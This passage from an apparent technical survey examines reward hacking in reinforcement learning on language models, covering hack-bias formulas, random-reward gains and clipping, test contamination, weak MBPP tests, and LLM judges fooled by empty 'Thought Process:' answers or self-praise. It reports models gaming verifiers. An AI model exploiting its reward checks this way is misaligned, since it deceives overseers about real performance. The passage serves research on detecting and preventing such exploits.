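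A phrase can also spread because it appears in correct answers. When a correct answer includes "add the first", its reward strengthens both the addition and the words that introduce it. As the model's arithmetic improves, it uses the phrase more often, and so receives more rewards for wrong sums that contain it. Egashira and colleagues give this explanation for rare phrases with a positive C(t), which they say the model learns alongside correct behaviour.

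### Hack bias and leakage

In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) derive a formula that includes both competition and shared parameters. They assume that the verifier never rejects a correct answer and that its rule doesn't change. Every answer is then correct, rejected, or a rewarded error, which they call a hack. The hacked share q is the fraction of rewarded answers that are hacks.

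Each of these three kinds of answer has an average gradient, the direction in parameter space that would make answers of that kind more probable. Call these directions h for hacks, g for correct answers and n for rejected answers. If the parameters follow the exact gradient of the average reward R, the log-odds of the hacked share change at the rate

R(1 − R) × [ (h − g)·(g − n) + q × |h − g|² ].

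The dot stands for the overlap between two directions, which is negative if a step in one undoes progress in the other.

The term q × |h − g|², called the **hack bias**, is never negative. Hacks contribute to the reward gradient in proportion to their share of the rewarded answers. As long as the gradients stay the same, growth in the hacked share makes further growth more likely.

Training is supposed to move the model from rejected towards correct answers. The term (h − g)·(g − n), the **correctness-to-hack leakage**, is positive if this movement also favours hacks over correct answers, and negative if it favours correct answers over hacks. Strong negative leakage can outweigh the hack bias and make the hacked share fall.

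Together the two terms create a tipping point. Suppose |h − g|² is 1. If the leakage is −0.3, the hacked share shrinks when it is below 30% and grows when it is above. The share grows from any starting level if the leakage is positive, and shrinks from any level if the leakage is below −1. The tipping point moves during training because the gradients change with the model.

The softmax model is a special case. With one answer of each kind, |h − g|² is 2 and the leakage is −1, so the tipping point is 50%. Hacks therefore gain on correct answers only if they are already more common, which matches the competition result. Shared parameters can move the tipping point to almost any other value.

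The four phrases allow a rough comparison, shown in the next table. The starting shares again assume 20% accuracy. The final shares assume that any phrase that spread ended up in almost every answer, so almost every answer earned a reward.

| Phrase | Hacked share before | Hacked share after | Oracle reward, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| "add the first" | 15% | 28% | 0.20 → 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | 21% | about 0% | 0.20 → 0.89 |
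| "to the result" | 28% | 32% | 0.20 → 0.68 |
| "reason step by" | 36% | 98% | 0.20 → 0.02 |

All four shares started below 50%, so the softmax model would have predicted that each would decline. For the two phrases with a negative C(t), a tipping point between 21% and 36% would fit the results. "Add the first" grew from only 15%, which requires a lower tipping point or positive leakage. Two cases on each side are too few to test the formula, and Moya and colleagues did not analyse these runs.

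### When a growing share lowers accuracy

With "add the first", the hacked share of rewarded answers doubled, but accuracy still rose. Accuracy equals R × (1 − q), where R is the average reward and q is the hacked share. R rose from 0.23 to nearly 1, which more than offset the increase in q.

Moya and colleagues prove when the balance tips. Accuracy falls while the average reward rises if, and only if, at some moment

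R × (rate of increase of q) > (1 − q) × (rate of increase of R).

The left side is the accuracy lost as hacks make up more of the rewarded answers, and the right side is the accuracy gained as the verifier rewards more answers overall. With "reason step by", R started at about 0.31 and 1 − q at 0.64, so accuracy would begin to fall once the hacked share grew about twice as fast as the average reward. Accuracy falls while the condition holds, even if only briefly, and may recover later.

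Moya and colleagues trained small models on a contextual bandit, a problem in which the model sees a situation and makes a single choice, with the hacked share starting at 10%, 30% or 50%. From 10%, average reward and accuracy both improved. From 30%, accuracy improved at first and then declined, although reward kept rising. From 50%, accuracy fell throughout the recorded period. The faulty rule was the same in each case, so the starting frequency changed the outcome. Stopping the 30% run early would have missed the decline in accuracy.

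They also trained Qwen2-0.5B to replace each digit in a sequence according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and every prompt included a hint with those two digits right and the earlier ones wrong. Before reinforcement learning, the model learned from examples that were 30% correct answers, 30% hacks (wrong answers that the verifier accepts) and 40% rejected answers. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of its answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct.

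If the model reproduced the equal shares in its examples, the softmax formula would predict no systematic advantage for either kind of rewarded answer, but hacks almost completely replaced the other kind. Shared parameters are a plausible reason, because copying a hint works for every prompt, whereas replacing every digit correctly takes several steps. However, the model's rates after fine-tuning may have differed from those in the examples, and this comparison tested only one starting mixture.

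The proofs apply to exact gradient steps, without sampling noise, clipping or the usual optimisers. They also describe one moment at a time, so the formula can't be used to predict whether a hacked share that is growing now will stop growing after the gradients change. A developer can't measure the hacked share from the rewards alone, because hacks and correct answers earn the same score.

### A possible answer to the puzzle

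The same kind of calculation can track how often a phrase appears instead of the hacked share. Neither Egashira and colleagues nor Moya and colleagues make this calculation, and it explains the published cases only under assumptions they did not test.

Let f be the frequency of the rewarded phrase, including correct and wrong answers that contain it, and let m be the share of correct answers without it. These are all the answers that earn a reward. If a and b are their average gradients, exact gradient ascent on the average reward changes the phrase's frequency at the proportional rate

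f × |a|² + m × (a·b).

The term f × |a|² comes from the phrase's own reward and is always positive, but it is small when the phrase is rare. The term m × (a·b) comes from correct answers that lack the phrase. If strengthening those answers also makes the phrase more likely, both terms push it up. If a·b is negative, strengthening them pushes the phrase down, even though no answer with the phrase is ever penalised.

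Suppose both gradients have a size of 1. For "let me verify", f is 0.059 and m is about 0.19, so the phrase would decline if the overlap were below about −0.31. For "reason step by", f is 0.128 and m is about 0.18, so only an overlap below about −0.69 would stop it from spreading. An overlap of −0.5 would eliminate the rarer phrase and spread the more common one. A positive overlap would let "add the first" spread even from a starting frequency of 5.1%.

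Early differences would then grow. If "let me verify" fell to 4% while correct answers without it rose to 60%, an overlap of −0.07 would be enough to keep it falling. If "reason step by" reached 50% and competing correct answers fell to 10%, no possible overlap could stop it from rising as long as the gradients were equal in size.

This would also explain why a negative C(t) could affect a rare phrase even though the oracle wasn't used in the updates. The faulty verifier still rewarded correct work, and because of shared parameters, reinforcing that work could suppress a phrase that usually accompanied mistakes. A common enough phrase would spread anyway because of its own reward.

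The explanation assumes that C(t) has the same sign as the overlap, but their signs can differ because C(t) compares how often answers succeed, while the overlap depends on how the network represents them. The gradients may also differ in size. Improbable tokens tend to produce large gradients, and the gradient for a phrase that works on every question keeps a consistent direction when averaged across the training set. Both effects would strengthen a rare trigger's gradient, so the gradient from correct work would have to oppose it more strongly. Comparing a·b at the start of the 60 phrase runs with which phrases later spread would test the idea directly.

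## Can a pattern spread when rewards are random?

In the experiments so far, the verifier's rewards depended on something in the answer, even if it was only a word. If the verifier instead rewards half of all rollouts at random, J is zero, and so is every pattern's average training advantage. Common rewarded answers also lose the edge described in the previous section, because no kind of answer is rewarded more often than any other.

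A pattern's frequency can still drift under random rewards, because some answers happen to be rewarded more than others at each step. In the idealised growth model these random changes average to zero, so the expected frequency stays where it started. If drift continued until either every answer or no answer contained the pattern, a pattern that started at 65% would end up in every answer in 65% of runs and in none in the other 35%. Accuracy would rise in some runs and fall in others, with no gain on average, so a gain that appears in run after run must have another cause.

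### A large gain from random rewards

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) reported such a gain in *Spurious Rewards*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised for mathematics, using GRPO with 64 questions per step and 16 rollouts per question, and changed only the reward between runs. The model started at 49.4% on the MATH-500 test, and the table shows its gain after 300 steps.

| Reward | Which answers earned 1 | Gain in points |
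|---|---|---|
| True | Correct answers | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | Answers matching the untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| Incorrect | Answers matching a most common answer that was wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | Half of all answers, by chance | 21.4 |
| Format | Answers with something in a box | 13.8 |

Only the random reward carries no information about the answer. A format reward favours answers that reach a final result. An incorrect label also favours finished answers, and it may be close to the right number, in which case it rewards reasoning that is mostly sound.

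The probability of a reward hardly affected the outcome. Shao and colleagues tried probabilities of 70%, 50%, 30% and 0.1%, and the model eventually gained 15 to 20 points each time. At 0.1%, only about 1.6% of groups contain a rewarded answer, or roughly one group per step, so the model improved even though each step typically reinforced a single randomly chosen answer. When no answer ever earned a reward, the model didn't change.

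Llama and OLMo2 models gained little from random rewards or became less accurate, and the general-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved clearly only with the other rewards. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 10.2 points from random rewards on the 2024 AIME, a difficult school competition, but the gains from spurious rewards largely disappeared on the 2025 AIME, whose questions are newer than the model.

### Code that no computer runs

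Before training, 65% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers to MATH-500 contained Python code. The model had no interpreter, so it wrote the program and then predicted the output itself. These answers were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the others. (A table in the paper gives 35.0% for the others, but only 28.0% fits the overall accuracy of 49.4%.) Code style therefore had a positive conditional advantage, of about +0.23 if all questions were equally hard.

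With random rewards, the share of answers written in code rose gradually to 95.6%. The other spurious rewards raised it to around 90% within 15 steps. True rewards also raised it at first, but it then fell as the model got better at solving problems in ordinary language.

The spread of code style explains only part of the gain. If answers in each style had stayed as accurate as before, raising the share of code to 95.6% would have brought accuracy to about 59.5%, a gain of 10 points instead of the actual 21.4. Shao and colleagues also tracked individual questions and found that, averaged over the rewards that changed the model's style, questions whose answers switched from ordinary language to code accounted for 58.3% of the improvement.

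Training probably changed other habits too. The untrained model tended to repeat itself, and rewarding it only for avoiding repetition also raised its accuracy. The checker could also read only 78.9% of the untrained model's answers under the default prompt.

The starting score of 49.4% is a weak baseline. When Shao and colleagues put a passage of Latin placeholder text before each question, the model scored 68.8% before any reinforcement learning, only two points below its score after training with random rewards. Other arbitrary text did not always help, but this result shows that the model could already solve many of the questions it seemed to learn to solve during training.

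### How clipping could favour common text

Shao and colleagues suspect that a pattern can spread under random rewards mainly because of clipping, GRPO's limit on changes in a token's probability. At each step, the software samples 1,024 answers and records the probability of every token. It then divides the answers into eight parts and updates the model after each. By the later parts, the model has changed slightly since it generated the answers, so the ratio of a token's current probability to its recorded one moves away from 1.

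A token stops contributing to the update once its ratio exceeds 1.2 in an answer with a positive advantage, or falls below 0.8 in an answer with a negative one. Between these limits, random rewards push every token up and down equally on average. Above 1.2 only the downward pushes remain, and below 0.8 only the upward ones. Clipping therefore pulls a token back towards its earlier probability even though the rewards carry no information.

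This pull is uneven because a probability can't exceed 1. For a token with a probability of 0.85, the upper limit would be 1.02, so clipping never resists a rise, but it pushes the probability back up if it falls below 0.68. A token at 0.02 meets resistance in both directions, above 0.024 and below 0.016. Updates to other text can still carry a token past these limits. Shao and colleagues argue that this unevenness concentrates the model on text it already favours, and code style was the most conspicuous pattern in Qwen2.5-Math-7B's output.

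The example is more extreme than the case it is meant to explain. With a cap of 1.2, only tokens with a probability above 83% can never reach the cap, and code style started at 65%. Suppose a single token decided between code at 65% and ordinary language at 35%. Clipping would resist pushing ordinary language above 42% or below 28%, which is a rise of 0.30 or a fall of 0.33 in logits. It would thus resist a move away from code slightly sooner than a move towards it. This bias is in the right direction but small when code is at 65%, although it grows as code becomes more common.

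To test the explanation, Shao and colleagues removed clipping in three separate ways: switching it off in the code, enlarging the batch so that each step had only one update, and sampling fewer answers so that one update covered them all. With a single update per step, every ratio is 1, so clipping has no effect. Random rewards gave no reliable improvement in any of these settings, while the runs with clipping improved consistently. The average probability of the sampled tokens rose with clipping and stayed roughly constant without it.

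The runs with one update per step were stable, but they also made only an eighth as many updates, which might have been too few for the model to change. The runs without clipping made the full number of updates, and their results varied greatly. Some reached high accuracy, so clipping is not necessary for a large gain, although it may make one more likely.

The model's improvement in the run that rewarded only 0.1% of answers is also hard to attribute to clipping. Each step had about one informative group, so most of its eight updates had no gradient. Clipping can act only after an earlier update has moved the probabilities. Leftover momentum in the optimiser could still move them, but otherwise clipping would have had few opportunities to act.

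### Does clipping carry a learning signal?

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, repeated the experiment on the same model and found nearly the opposite. Accuracy could decline with clipping and often improved without it. They also tried stricter clipping limits of 0.15 and 0.1 instead of 0.2. Some runs failed to improve at either setting, but those that improved reached about 70% accuracy regardless of the limit.

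Chen and colleagues also found that the upper limit never took effect for more than 0.2% of tokens. From this they derived that, with their training settings, the part of the objective that clipping doesn't change is at least 17 times as large as the correction that clipping makes. They conclude that the clipping bias provides no meaningful learning signal.

The bound doesn't prove this by itself, because it compares only sizes. With random rewards, the larger part averages to zero, but a bias can keep the same direction. Over N answers, the random part grows in proportion to √N, while a steady bias grows in proportion to N. A bias that was 17 times smaller per answer but always pointed the same way would match the random part after about 300 answers, fewer than either team sampled in one step. The runs that improved without clipping are stronger evidence against the clipping explanation.

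Chen and colleagues found that clipping lowered the model's entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability over different answers, and that entropy rose when they removed clipping. This matches the rise in token probability that Shao and colleagues observed. The two groups disagree about whether concentrating probability on fewer answers produces the gain in accuracy. Accuracy improved in some of Chen and colleagues' runs while entropy was rising, so concentration can't be the only cause.

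It is still unclear why the two sets of runs differ. Chen and colleagues matched most of the settings and point to the prompt. They say the original study's prompt did not ask for a boxed answer, but the default prompt printed in *Spurious Rewards* does. Chen and colleagues also describe a critique by Oertell and colleagues, who found no consistent improvement from random rewards but used different training questions, shorter answers and a learning rate five times smaller.

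Shao and colleagues now support the clipping explanation more firmly. They left the exact mechanism to future work in the first version of their paper, but in the revised abstract of February 2026 they present clipping bias as the explanation. They also state there that the gains from random rewards "do not reflect genuine capability improvements".

### Had the model seen the test?

Clipping could explain how training amplifies a habit, but it doesn't determine which habits the model has. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, propose that Qwen2.5 had memorised the test questions. Its enormous web training data may have included published benchmarks and their solutions. Random rewards could then have made the model retrieve answers it had already memorised.

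Researchers gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 question and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest of the question word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the correct answer in 53.6%. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a test released after the Qwen models, Qwen reproduced none of the questions exactly and answered 2.0% correctly.

This is good evidence that the model had seen MATH-500. To test whether that explains the gain, the researchers generated new arithmetic problems, such as long expressions with fractions and powers, and trained the same model on them. True rewards steadily improved its accuracy. Random rewards made training unstable and produced no reliable gain, and rewarding only wrong answers quickly damaged the model. The researchers argue that random rewards should have helped here too if general mathematical ability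 had caused the original gain.

The new problems require a different skill from MATH-500, whereas the argument depends on their differing only in being unseen. MATH-500 covers algebra, geometry and other school topics, while the new problems require long exact calculations, on which Qwen's accuracy fell with every added step. On such problems, the model may have had no frequent and successful habit for training to amplify.

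Some of the results from Shao and colleagues are consistent with memorisation, particularly the lack of gains on the 2025 AIME. But the researchers also report that the model remained accurate when the numbers in familiar benchmark questions changed, which it could not do by reciting stored answers. When the story around the numbers changed, the model stopped using code. Familiar questions may therefore lead the model to use a familiar method as well as recall a familiar answer.

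*Reasoning or Memorization?* offers another explanation for part of the gain. The untrained Qwen models did much worse with the official chat template, which marks the text as a conversation, than without it. Training largely brought Qwen2.5-Math-7B up to the score it already reached without the template. The paper takes this as a sign of memory recall, but a model adapting to an unfamiliar format would improve in the same way on questions it had never seen.

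*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks for memorisation inside the network and attributes it to particular layers. Its tests count a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. That would also include questions the model got right because it switched to a better method or put its answer in a readable form, so the tests can't easily separate memorisation from these other causes.

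### Gains on tasks the model already knows

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) reply in *Mirage or Method?* that random rewards can help without contamination if the model is already good at the task. They measure how good it is by the chance that at least one of several attempts is correct. They used DAPO to train Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics and on logic puzzles, then tested both models on a range of tasks. The Operation and Cipher questions in the table come from KOR-Bench, a test meant to depend little on prior knowledge. BBH is a collection of tasks that need several steps of reasoning.

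| Model and test | Before | Random rewards | True rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MATH-500 | 40.8 | 57.5 | 71.0 |
| Qwen, Operation | 27.2 | 53.6 | 82.4 |
| Llama, Operation | 60.4 | 69.2 | 76.0 |
| Qwen, Cipher | 4.8 | 3.6 | 20.4 |
| Qwen, BBH | 45.2 | 32.7 | 62.7 |
| Llama, MATH-500 | 32.5 | 26.8 | 38.6 |

Neither model could complete any truncated Operation question word for word, yet both improved on these questions after training with random rewards. A model can therefore gain from random rewards without having memorised the test questions. Llama was one of the two models, so the effect is not confined to Qwen. True rewards did better in every row, by a wide margin in most.

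Prior ability only roughly predicts whether random rewards will help. Qwen's single-attempt accuracy was higher on BBH than on Operation, but random rewards lowered its accuracy on BBH and nearly doubled it on Operation. Qwen also rose from 1.5% to 10.2% on one set of puzzles that the paper classes as unfamiliar. On Operation, Llama gained 8.8 points with random rewards, 9.6 with rewards that favoured wrong answers and 8.4 with rewards that required only a format. Such similar gains could come from something all the runs had in common, such as practice at producing complete answers.

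Chen and colleagues also find that stronger models gain more. A version of Llama-3.1-8B trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers improved from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps without clipping, before its training broke down around step 150. It also improved with clipping. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not achieve similar gains, even though the test may have been in its training data. This is some evidence that contamination alone is not enough to produce the gains. The Llama result is poor evidence that a model can gain without contamination, because the paper's main text describes the models it was derived from as contaminated on this test, while the appendix calls the Llama family uncontaminated.

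To explain the difference, Chen and colleagues calculate how much advantage random rewards take away from correct answers. In a group of G answers with n correct, the average loss is n(G − n)/G, measured before division by the standard deviation. For a group of 16, that is 4 when eight answers are correct and 1.75 when 14 are, so a strong model loses less. The loss also varies less from group to group for the stronger model, which can explain its smoother training. But the average loss equals the entire advantage that true rewards would have given, so random rewards leave correct answers with an average advantage of zero in both cases. The calculation therefore doesn't explain why a strong model should improve.

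Random rewards could raise accuracy when they concentrate a model's output on the answers it already gives most often. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time on 60% of the questions and 20% of the time on the rest, and its wrong answers to any given question are all the same. Its accuracy is 56%. If training makes it always give its most common answer, accuracy rises to 60%. If only 40% of the questions were in the first group, the same training would lower accuracy from 44% to 40%. This fits what Chen and colleagues found when they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on harder competition problems, where its accuracy fluctuated without improving much.

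### When common habits help and when they hurt

When rewards are random, a pattern's association with correct answers has no direct effect on whether the pattern spreads, because the update doesn't depend on correctness. If the pattern does spread, that association affects how accuracy changes. Shao and colleagues tested this effect on accuracy by making several models begin each answer with the sentence "Let's solve this using Python."

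| Model | Answers with code before | Correct with code | Correct without | Change when told to use Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65.0% | 60.9% | 28.0% | +15.0 points |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 53.6% | 52.6% | 17.2% | +24.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.2% | 39.9% | 61.5% | −19.4 |
| OLMo2-7B-SFT | 98.0% | 21.0% | 40.0% | −2.8 |

In all four models, the sign of the change matches the association between code and success, but its size doesn't follow from how often the model used code. Qwen2.5-7B already used code in 92% of its answers, so the opening sentence must have changed more than how often code appeared.

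The researchers also trained models with a reward for any answer containing "python", correct or not. Within 20 steps, more than 99% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers contained code, and its accuracy improved. Egashira and colleagues' "python" rule had the opposite effect on a different Qwen model, in which the word appeared alongside made-up results rather than a method that worked.

To check how much code contributed to the spurious gains, Shao and colleagues withheld the reward from answers containing "python". The format reward then stopped helping Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but the incorrect reward worked as well as before on MATH-500. For OLMo2-7B-SFT, whose code was usually wrong, this condition turned losses into gains of 8.9 points with the format reward and 5.5 with the incorrect reward.

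Qwen2.5-7B is also hard to reconcile with the idea that random rewards amplify whatever is common. The model initially used code in 92% of its answers. If that had risen to 100% and nothing else had changed, its accuracy would have fallen slightly, to 39.9%. But *Mirage or Method?* reports that random rewards raised its accuracy by 16.7 points. Either the model used less code or another habit outweighed the effect of the code, and frequency alone doesn't determine which habit prevails.

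A pattern that starts out more frequent still has a better chance of taking over when rewards are random. None of these studies varied starting frequency on its own, but the drift model gives a baseline. In that model, which leaves out clipping, code style starting at 65% would take over in about two runs out of three. The phrase "let me verify", starting at 5.9%, would take over in about one run in 17 and disappear in the rest.

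## Do real verifiers and reward models behave this way?

A planted rule is an unusually simple error because the researcher knows the trigger, it works on every question, and the verifier usually rewards it every time. Errors in ordinary software tests and language-model judges come from unintended gaps. Some stayed at about the same level throughout training, while others spread to nearly everything the model wrote.

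### Software tests that accept wrong programs

MBPP is a collection of short Python exercises with about three tests each. A wrong program can pass all of them, and it will do so every time, so these errors don't average out as random errors do. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang trained the same models twice on the same 250 exercises, once with the original tests as the verifier and once with tests from MBPP+, an extension with about 105 automatically generated tests per exercise. Zhang preregistered the comparison, fixing the main analysis before collecting the data.

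Each version ran for 400 steps of GRPO with five random seeds. The main model was Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, and Zhang repeated the comparison with similarly small DeepSeek and Llama models. Zhang also used the harder kind of test to score the trained models on 292 new exercises.

For the Qwen model, the original tests gave 8.37 points more reward during training than the harder ones. On new exercises, the version trained with the harder tests scored only 0.20 points higher. The one-sided 95% upper bound on the gap was 0.75 points, half the margin Zhang had chosen in advance.

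This is less reassuring than it looks, because both versions improved on the starting model by only about two points, averaged over the new exercises. The original tests could therefore have reduced the improvement by about a third and still produced these results.

Wrong programs did not spread either. They made up 14.5% of the rewarded answers in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, a difference that chance could explain. Their share was also flat for the Llama model and fell slightly for the DeepSeek model. The theory of Rad and colleagues predicts that accepted errors eventually disappear if J is positive, so only the DeepSeek share moved in the expected direction.

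Since 400 steps might have been too few, Zhang also trained the DeepSeek and Llama models for 800 steps, with three seeds for each set of tests. The share of wrong programs again didn't grow. The evidence is fairly strong for the DeepSeek model, but the Llama runs were noisier and would have missed a rise of about four percentage points more often than not.

### Selecting old mistakes or learning new ones

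Training with weak tests can make wrong programs that pass more common without teaching the model anything new. Suppose 100 attempts at an exercise include 30 correct programs, 10 wrong ones that pass the tests and 60 that fail. If training favours all passing programs equally, the next 100 attempts might include 45 correct programs and 15 wrong ones that pass. The number of wrong programs that pass has risen, but they are still a quarter of the rewarded answers. Zhang calls this selection of errors that the model already makes. If the model instead learned to exploit the tests, wrong programs would make up a larger share of the rewarded answers.

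The flat shares support selection as the explanation, and so do samples from the three untrained models. Zhang kept only the samples that passed the original tests and failed the harder ones, then looked for 11 wrong outputs that had recurred during training. For 9 of the 11, the untrained models' accepted programs gave the same wrong output at least as often as the trained models' did. On the exercise that produced the most persistent errors, all 55 programs confirmed as wrong were different, so training had not converged on a single wrong program.

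The tests sometimes pushed the models towards wrong programs. In 12% to 14% of the groups with at least one passing program, every passing program was a false positive, so correct programs received no positive advantage. In groups where both correct programs and false positives passed, they received the same advantage.

If the mistakes predate training, a check before training should be able to find them. Zhang sampled 16 programs per exercise from the untrained model and calculated what fraction of those passing the original tests failed the harder ones. Ranking the exercises by this fraction gave a similar order to ranking them by the share of their later reward that went to false positives. The Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, was 0.80 for the Qwen model, 0.81 for DeepSeek and 0.70 for Llama. On the 77 exercises that the check flagged for Qwen, 45.9% of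 the rewarded answers were false positives, compared with 2.1% on the others.

The audit predicted where errors would earn rewards, but not whether rewarding them would hurt performance. On new exercises whose original tests were weak, the Qwen model finished 1.6 points lower when trained with the original tests than with the harder ones, while the DeepSeek model finished 1.4 points higher.

The harder tests also make mistakes. Zhang examined all 2,821 programs from the Qwen runs that were rewarded but failed the harder tests, and confirmed that 47.6% were wrong. The others included correct code that a faulty test rejected, programs that failed on inputs the exercise didn't allow, and timeouts. Some of the 8.37-point difference in reward therefore probably came from the harder tests rejecting good programs.

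### Correct answers that real checkers reject

Checkers that compare a final answer with a key tend to make the opposite error, rejecting correct answers. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of 226,000 rejected answers in which 38.5% were correct. Most of the correct ones differed from the key only in language, formatting or notation.

Rejecting correct answers had only a mild effect on training, as it did when Egashira and colleagues planted false negatives. The model learned more slowly at first and finished with a score of 51.82, compared with 54.46 when a small language model reviewed the rejected answers and restored the correct ones. In another experiment described by Gupta and Joshi, models learned to add the box that the checker looked for.

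The 2.6-point loss is larger than the loss from the planted ban on "\[", which a model could get around by dropping one piece of formatting. Natural rejections have many causes, and a correct fraction that the checker can't match to a decimal may need a different fix from a correct answer in the wrong language.

### Judges that accept empty answers

Rules work poorly for grading free-form answers, so developers often ask a second language model whether an answer agrees with the reference. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run that collapsed when it used such a judge. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions with REINFORCE, a simpler relative of GRPO, and used the much larger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge.

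The model's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. Given 5,000 new questions, the trained model answered 94.26% of them with only "Thought Process:" and nearly all the others with a similar opening line. The judge accepted about 90% of these answers.

The planted "Certainly" was also an opening phrase, but the model still went on to solve the sum after it, and its accuracy only levelled off. The difference is probably due to how each verifier treated the rest of the answer. The planted rule gave full marks whatever followed "Certainly", so the model lost no reward by continuing. A judge can compare a finished solution with the reference and reject it if the result is wrong, but an opening line on its own contains no result to compare.

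The judge rejected about one opening line in ten, so a correct solution could still have earned slightly more than an opening line alone. Qwen partly recovered when Egashira and colleagues' verifier accepted "python" only 80% of the time. But training can bring solutions back only if the model still writes some, and at least 99% of the final answers in Zhao and colleagues' run were opening lines with no solution. Zhao and colleagues analyse only this one collapsed run, so their result shows that such a collapse can happen but not how often.

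Li, Wu and Liu (2025) provide a better estimate in *AdvJudge-Zero* because they repeated the training with ten seeds. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct with GRPO for 500 steps on 500 problems from the MATH collection, with Qwen3-30B-A3B as the judge. Five of the ten runs collapsed, as did three of ten on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. Across both collections, 88% of the answers the judge wrongly approved were empty. All ten runs used the same settings, so chance had a large part in which ones collapsed.

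"Collapse" has a looser meaning here than in the planted experiments. Li and colleagues counted a run as collapsed if the judge wrongly accepted at least 200 of the 8,000 answers (2.5%). Some runs went much further, since runs on MATH averaged 655 false positives and half of the runs ended with answers averaging fewer than 30 words. Average accuracy was 15.4%, compared with 19.0% under an improved judge. That loss is small compared with the loss from the planted "python" rule, partly because such a small model had little accuracy to lose.

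### What changed when the judge or the model changed

To make the judge harder to fool, Li and colleagues fine-tuned it on 10,000 examples, half of them acceptable answers and half answers it should reject. The latter included short strings that an automated search had found the judge wrongly accepted. With the fine-tuned judge, none of the ten runs on either collection reached 200 false positives. The average on MATH fell from 655 to 42, and the number of approved empty answers across both collections fell from 11,594 to 74.

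The improvement had limits. Two of the ten MATH runs still ended with very short answers, although the judge no longer rewarded many of them by mistake. Gupta and Joshi also report that a new search found strings that hardened judges accepted 8.75% to 31% of the time. The model had not found those strings during training, but a different model might.

A larger model exploited the original judge less. Three runs with Qwen2.5-7B produced 96, 164 and 191 false positives, all below the threshold. The reward rule from the earlier section on collapse suggests an explanation. Suppose the judge accepts 40% of empty answers. An empty answer then gets more reward than the average attempt if the model solves 15% of the problems, but less if it solves 60%, in which case training should remove empty answers.

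Changing the judge to general-verifier, a model built to check answers, had the opposite effect, and all five runs collapsed. The model being trained produced solutions that stopped before the final result, and the verifier filled in its own result and approved it. Specialised training therefore does not guarantee that a judge will remain reliable when another model is trained against it.

Other learned scorers show the same range of outcomes in the experiments that Gupta and Joshi summarise:

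- Huang and colleagues trained against a fine-tuned verifier that writes its verdict as text. Its reward and the oracle reward separated near step 450. A discriminative verifier, which outputs a score directly, held up.
- Agrawal and colleagues used a process reward model, a network meant to score individual steps of reasoning, as the whole reward. The accuracy of a 1.5B model on GSM8K went from 71.11% to 31.16%.
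- Plesner and colleagues saw a plateau when a 4B model judged programs. The best reward was 0.704, compared with 0.871 with a 30B judge.

In another experiment with a process reward model, 43% of the reward gained in training disappeared when researchers rephrased the answers, so much of the gain apparently came from wording. Rewards can also fail when there is no separate judge. In one run that treated the model's own most common answer as the correct one, the share of correct rewards fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within roughly 260 steps while the training reward kept rising.

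### How long a model takes to find an error

A run that ends without a problem may have stopped before the model began to exploit an error. The runs that collapsed in *AdvJudge-Zero* settled on empty answers within about 170 steps, whereas Huang and colleagues' verifier lasted more than twice as long.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a way to measure this delay. The researchers combined an ordinary language-model judge with a second judge that they had given a known bias, such as favouring answers that praise themselves. Both judges score open-ended answers against a rubric, a list of criteria. Because the researchers chose the bias, they could tell when the model began to exploit it. The design therefore falls between a planted keyword and a natural error.

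Gupta and Joshi report that the models exploited six of the eight biases, after 68 to 478 steps, and never exploited the other two. Biases less related to the task took longer to exploit. Features closely related to the task may spread the way rare phrases with a positive conditional advantage do, through rewards for the good answers that contain them. However, closeness to the task and conditional advantage are different measurements.

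The survey lists this study among several that use only one seed or one pairing of model and judge, so some of the variation in timing may be due to chance. Even so, a 400-step run would have missed the slowest of the six. Zhang's 800-step comparison is therefore more informative, but it used different exercises and models.

Natural judge errors can also become gradually more frequent. When researchers trained a model on medical questions with a weak judge, the judge was wrong about 39% of the rubric criteria for which it newly gave the model credit at first, and 65% later. With a stronger judge, this share showed no such trend. But judges without the rubric still preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% of the prompts, so the rubric itself was probably missing something that made answers good.

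Open-ended tasks have no real oracle, which limits what any of these experiments can establish. In one study, models trained with judges that reason before giving a verdict produced answers that also fooled the stronger judge that served as the study's standard. The models' answers won 89.6% of comparisons on a creative-writing test. A researcher who relied on that judge would have counted this as an improvement.

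### A programmed checker that models learned to exploit

Exact, programmed checkers can be unsafe too, although the results on MBPP might suggest that only language-model judges are. In an experiment by Helff and colleagues, which Gupta and Joshi summarise, the model received labelled examples and had to find the logical rule behind the labels. The checker tested only whether the answer produced the right labels, so a model could pass by listing each example with its label, without finding any rule.

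From about step 250, the reward kept rising while true performance stalled, and by step 500 the gap between them was 3.5 points out of 10. On hard tasks, one model trained with verifiable rewards listed particular examples instead of giving a rule up to 74% of the time. A stricter checker kept the gap close to zero. It also tests whether an answer still works when the problem appears in an equivalent form, so it rejects lists of examples but accepts genuine rules.

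Like the weak MBPP tests, this checker is deterministic and accepts certain wrong answers every time. But here the model can use the same method, listing the examples, on every problem.

### Exploits that a model brings to training

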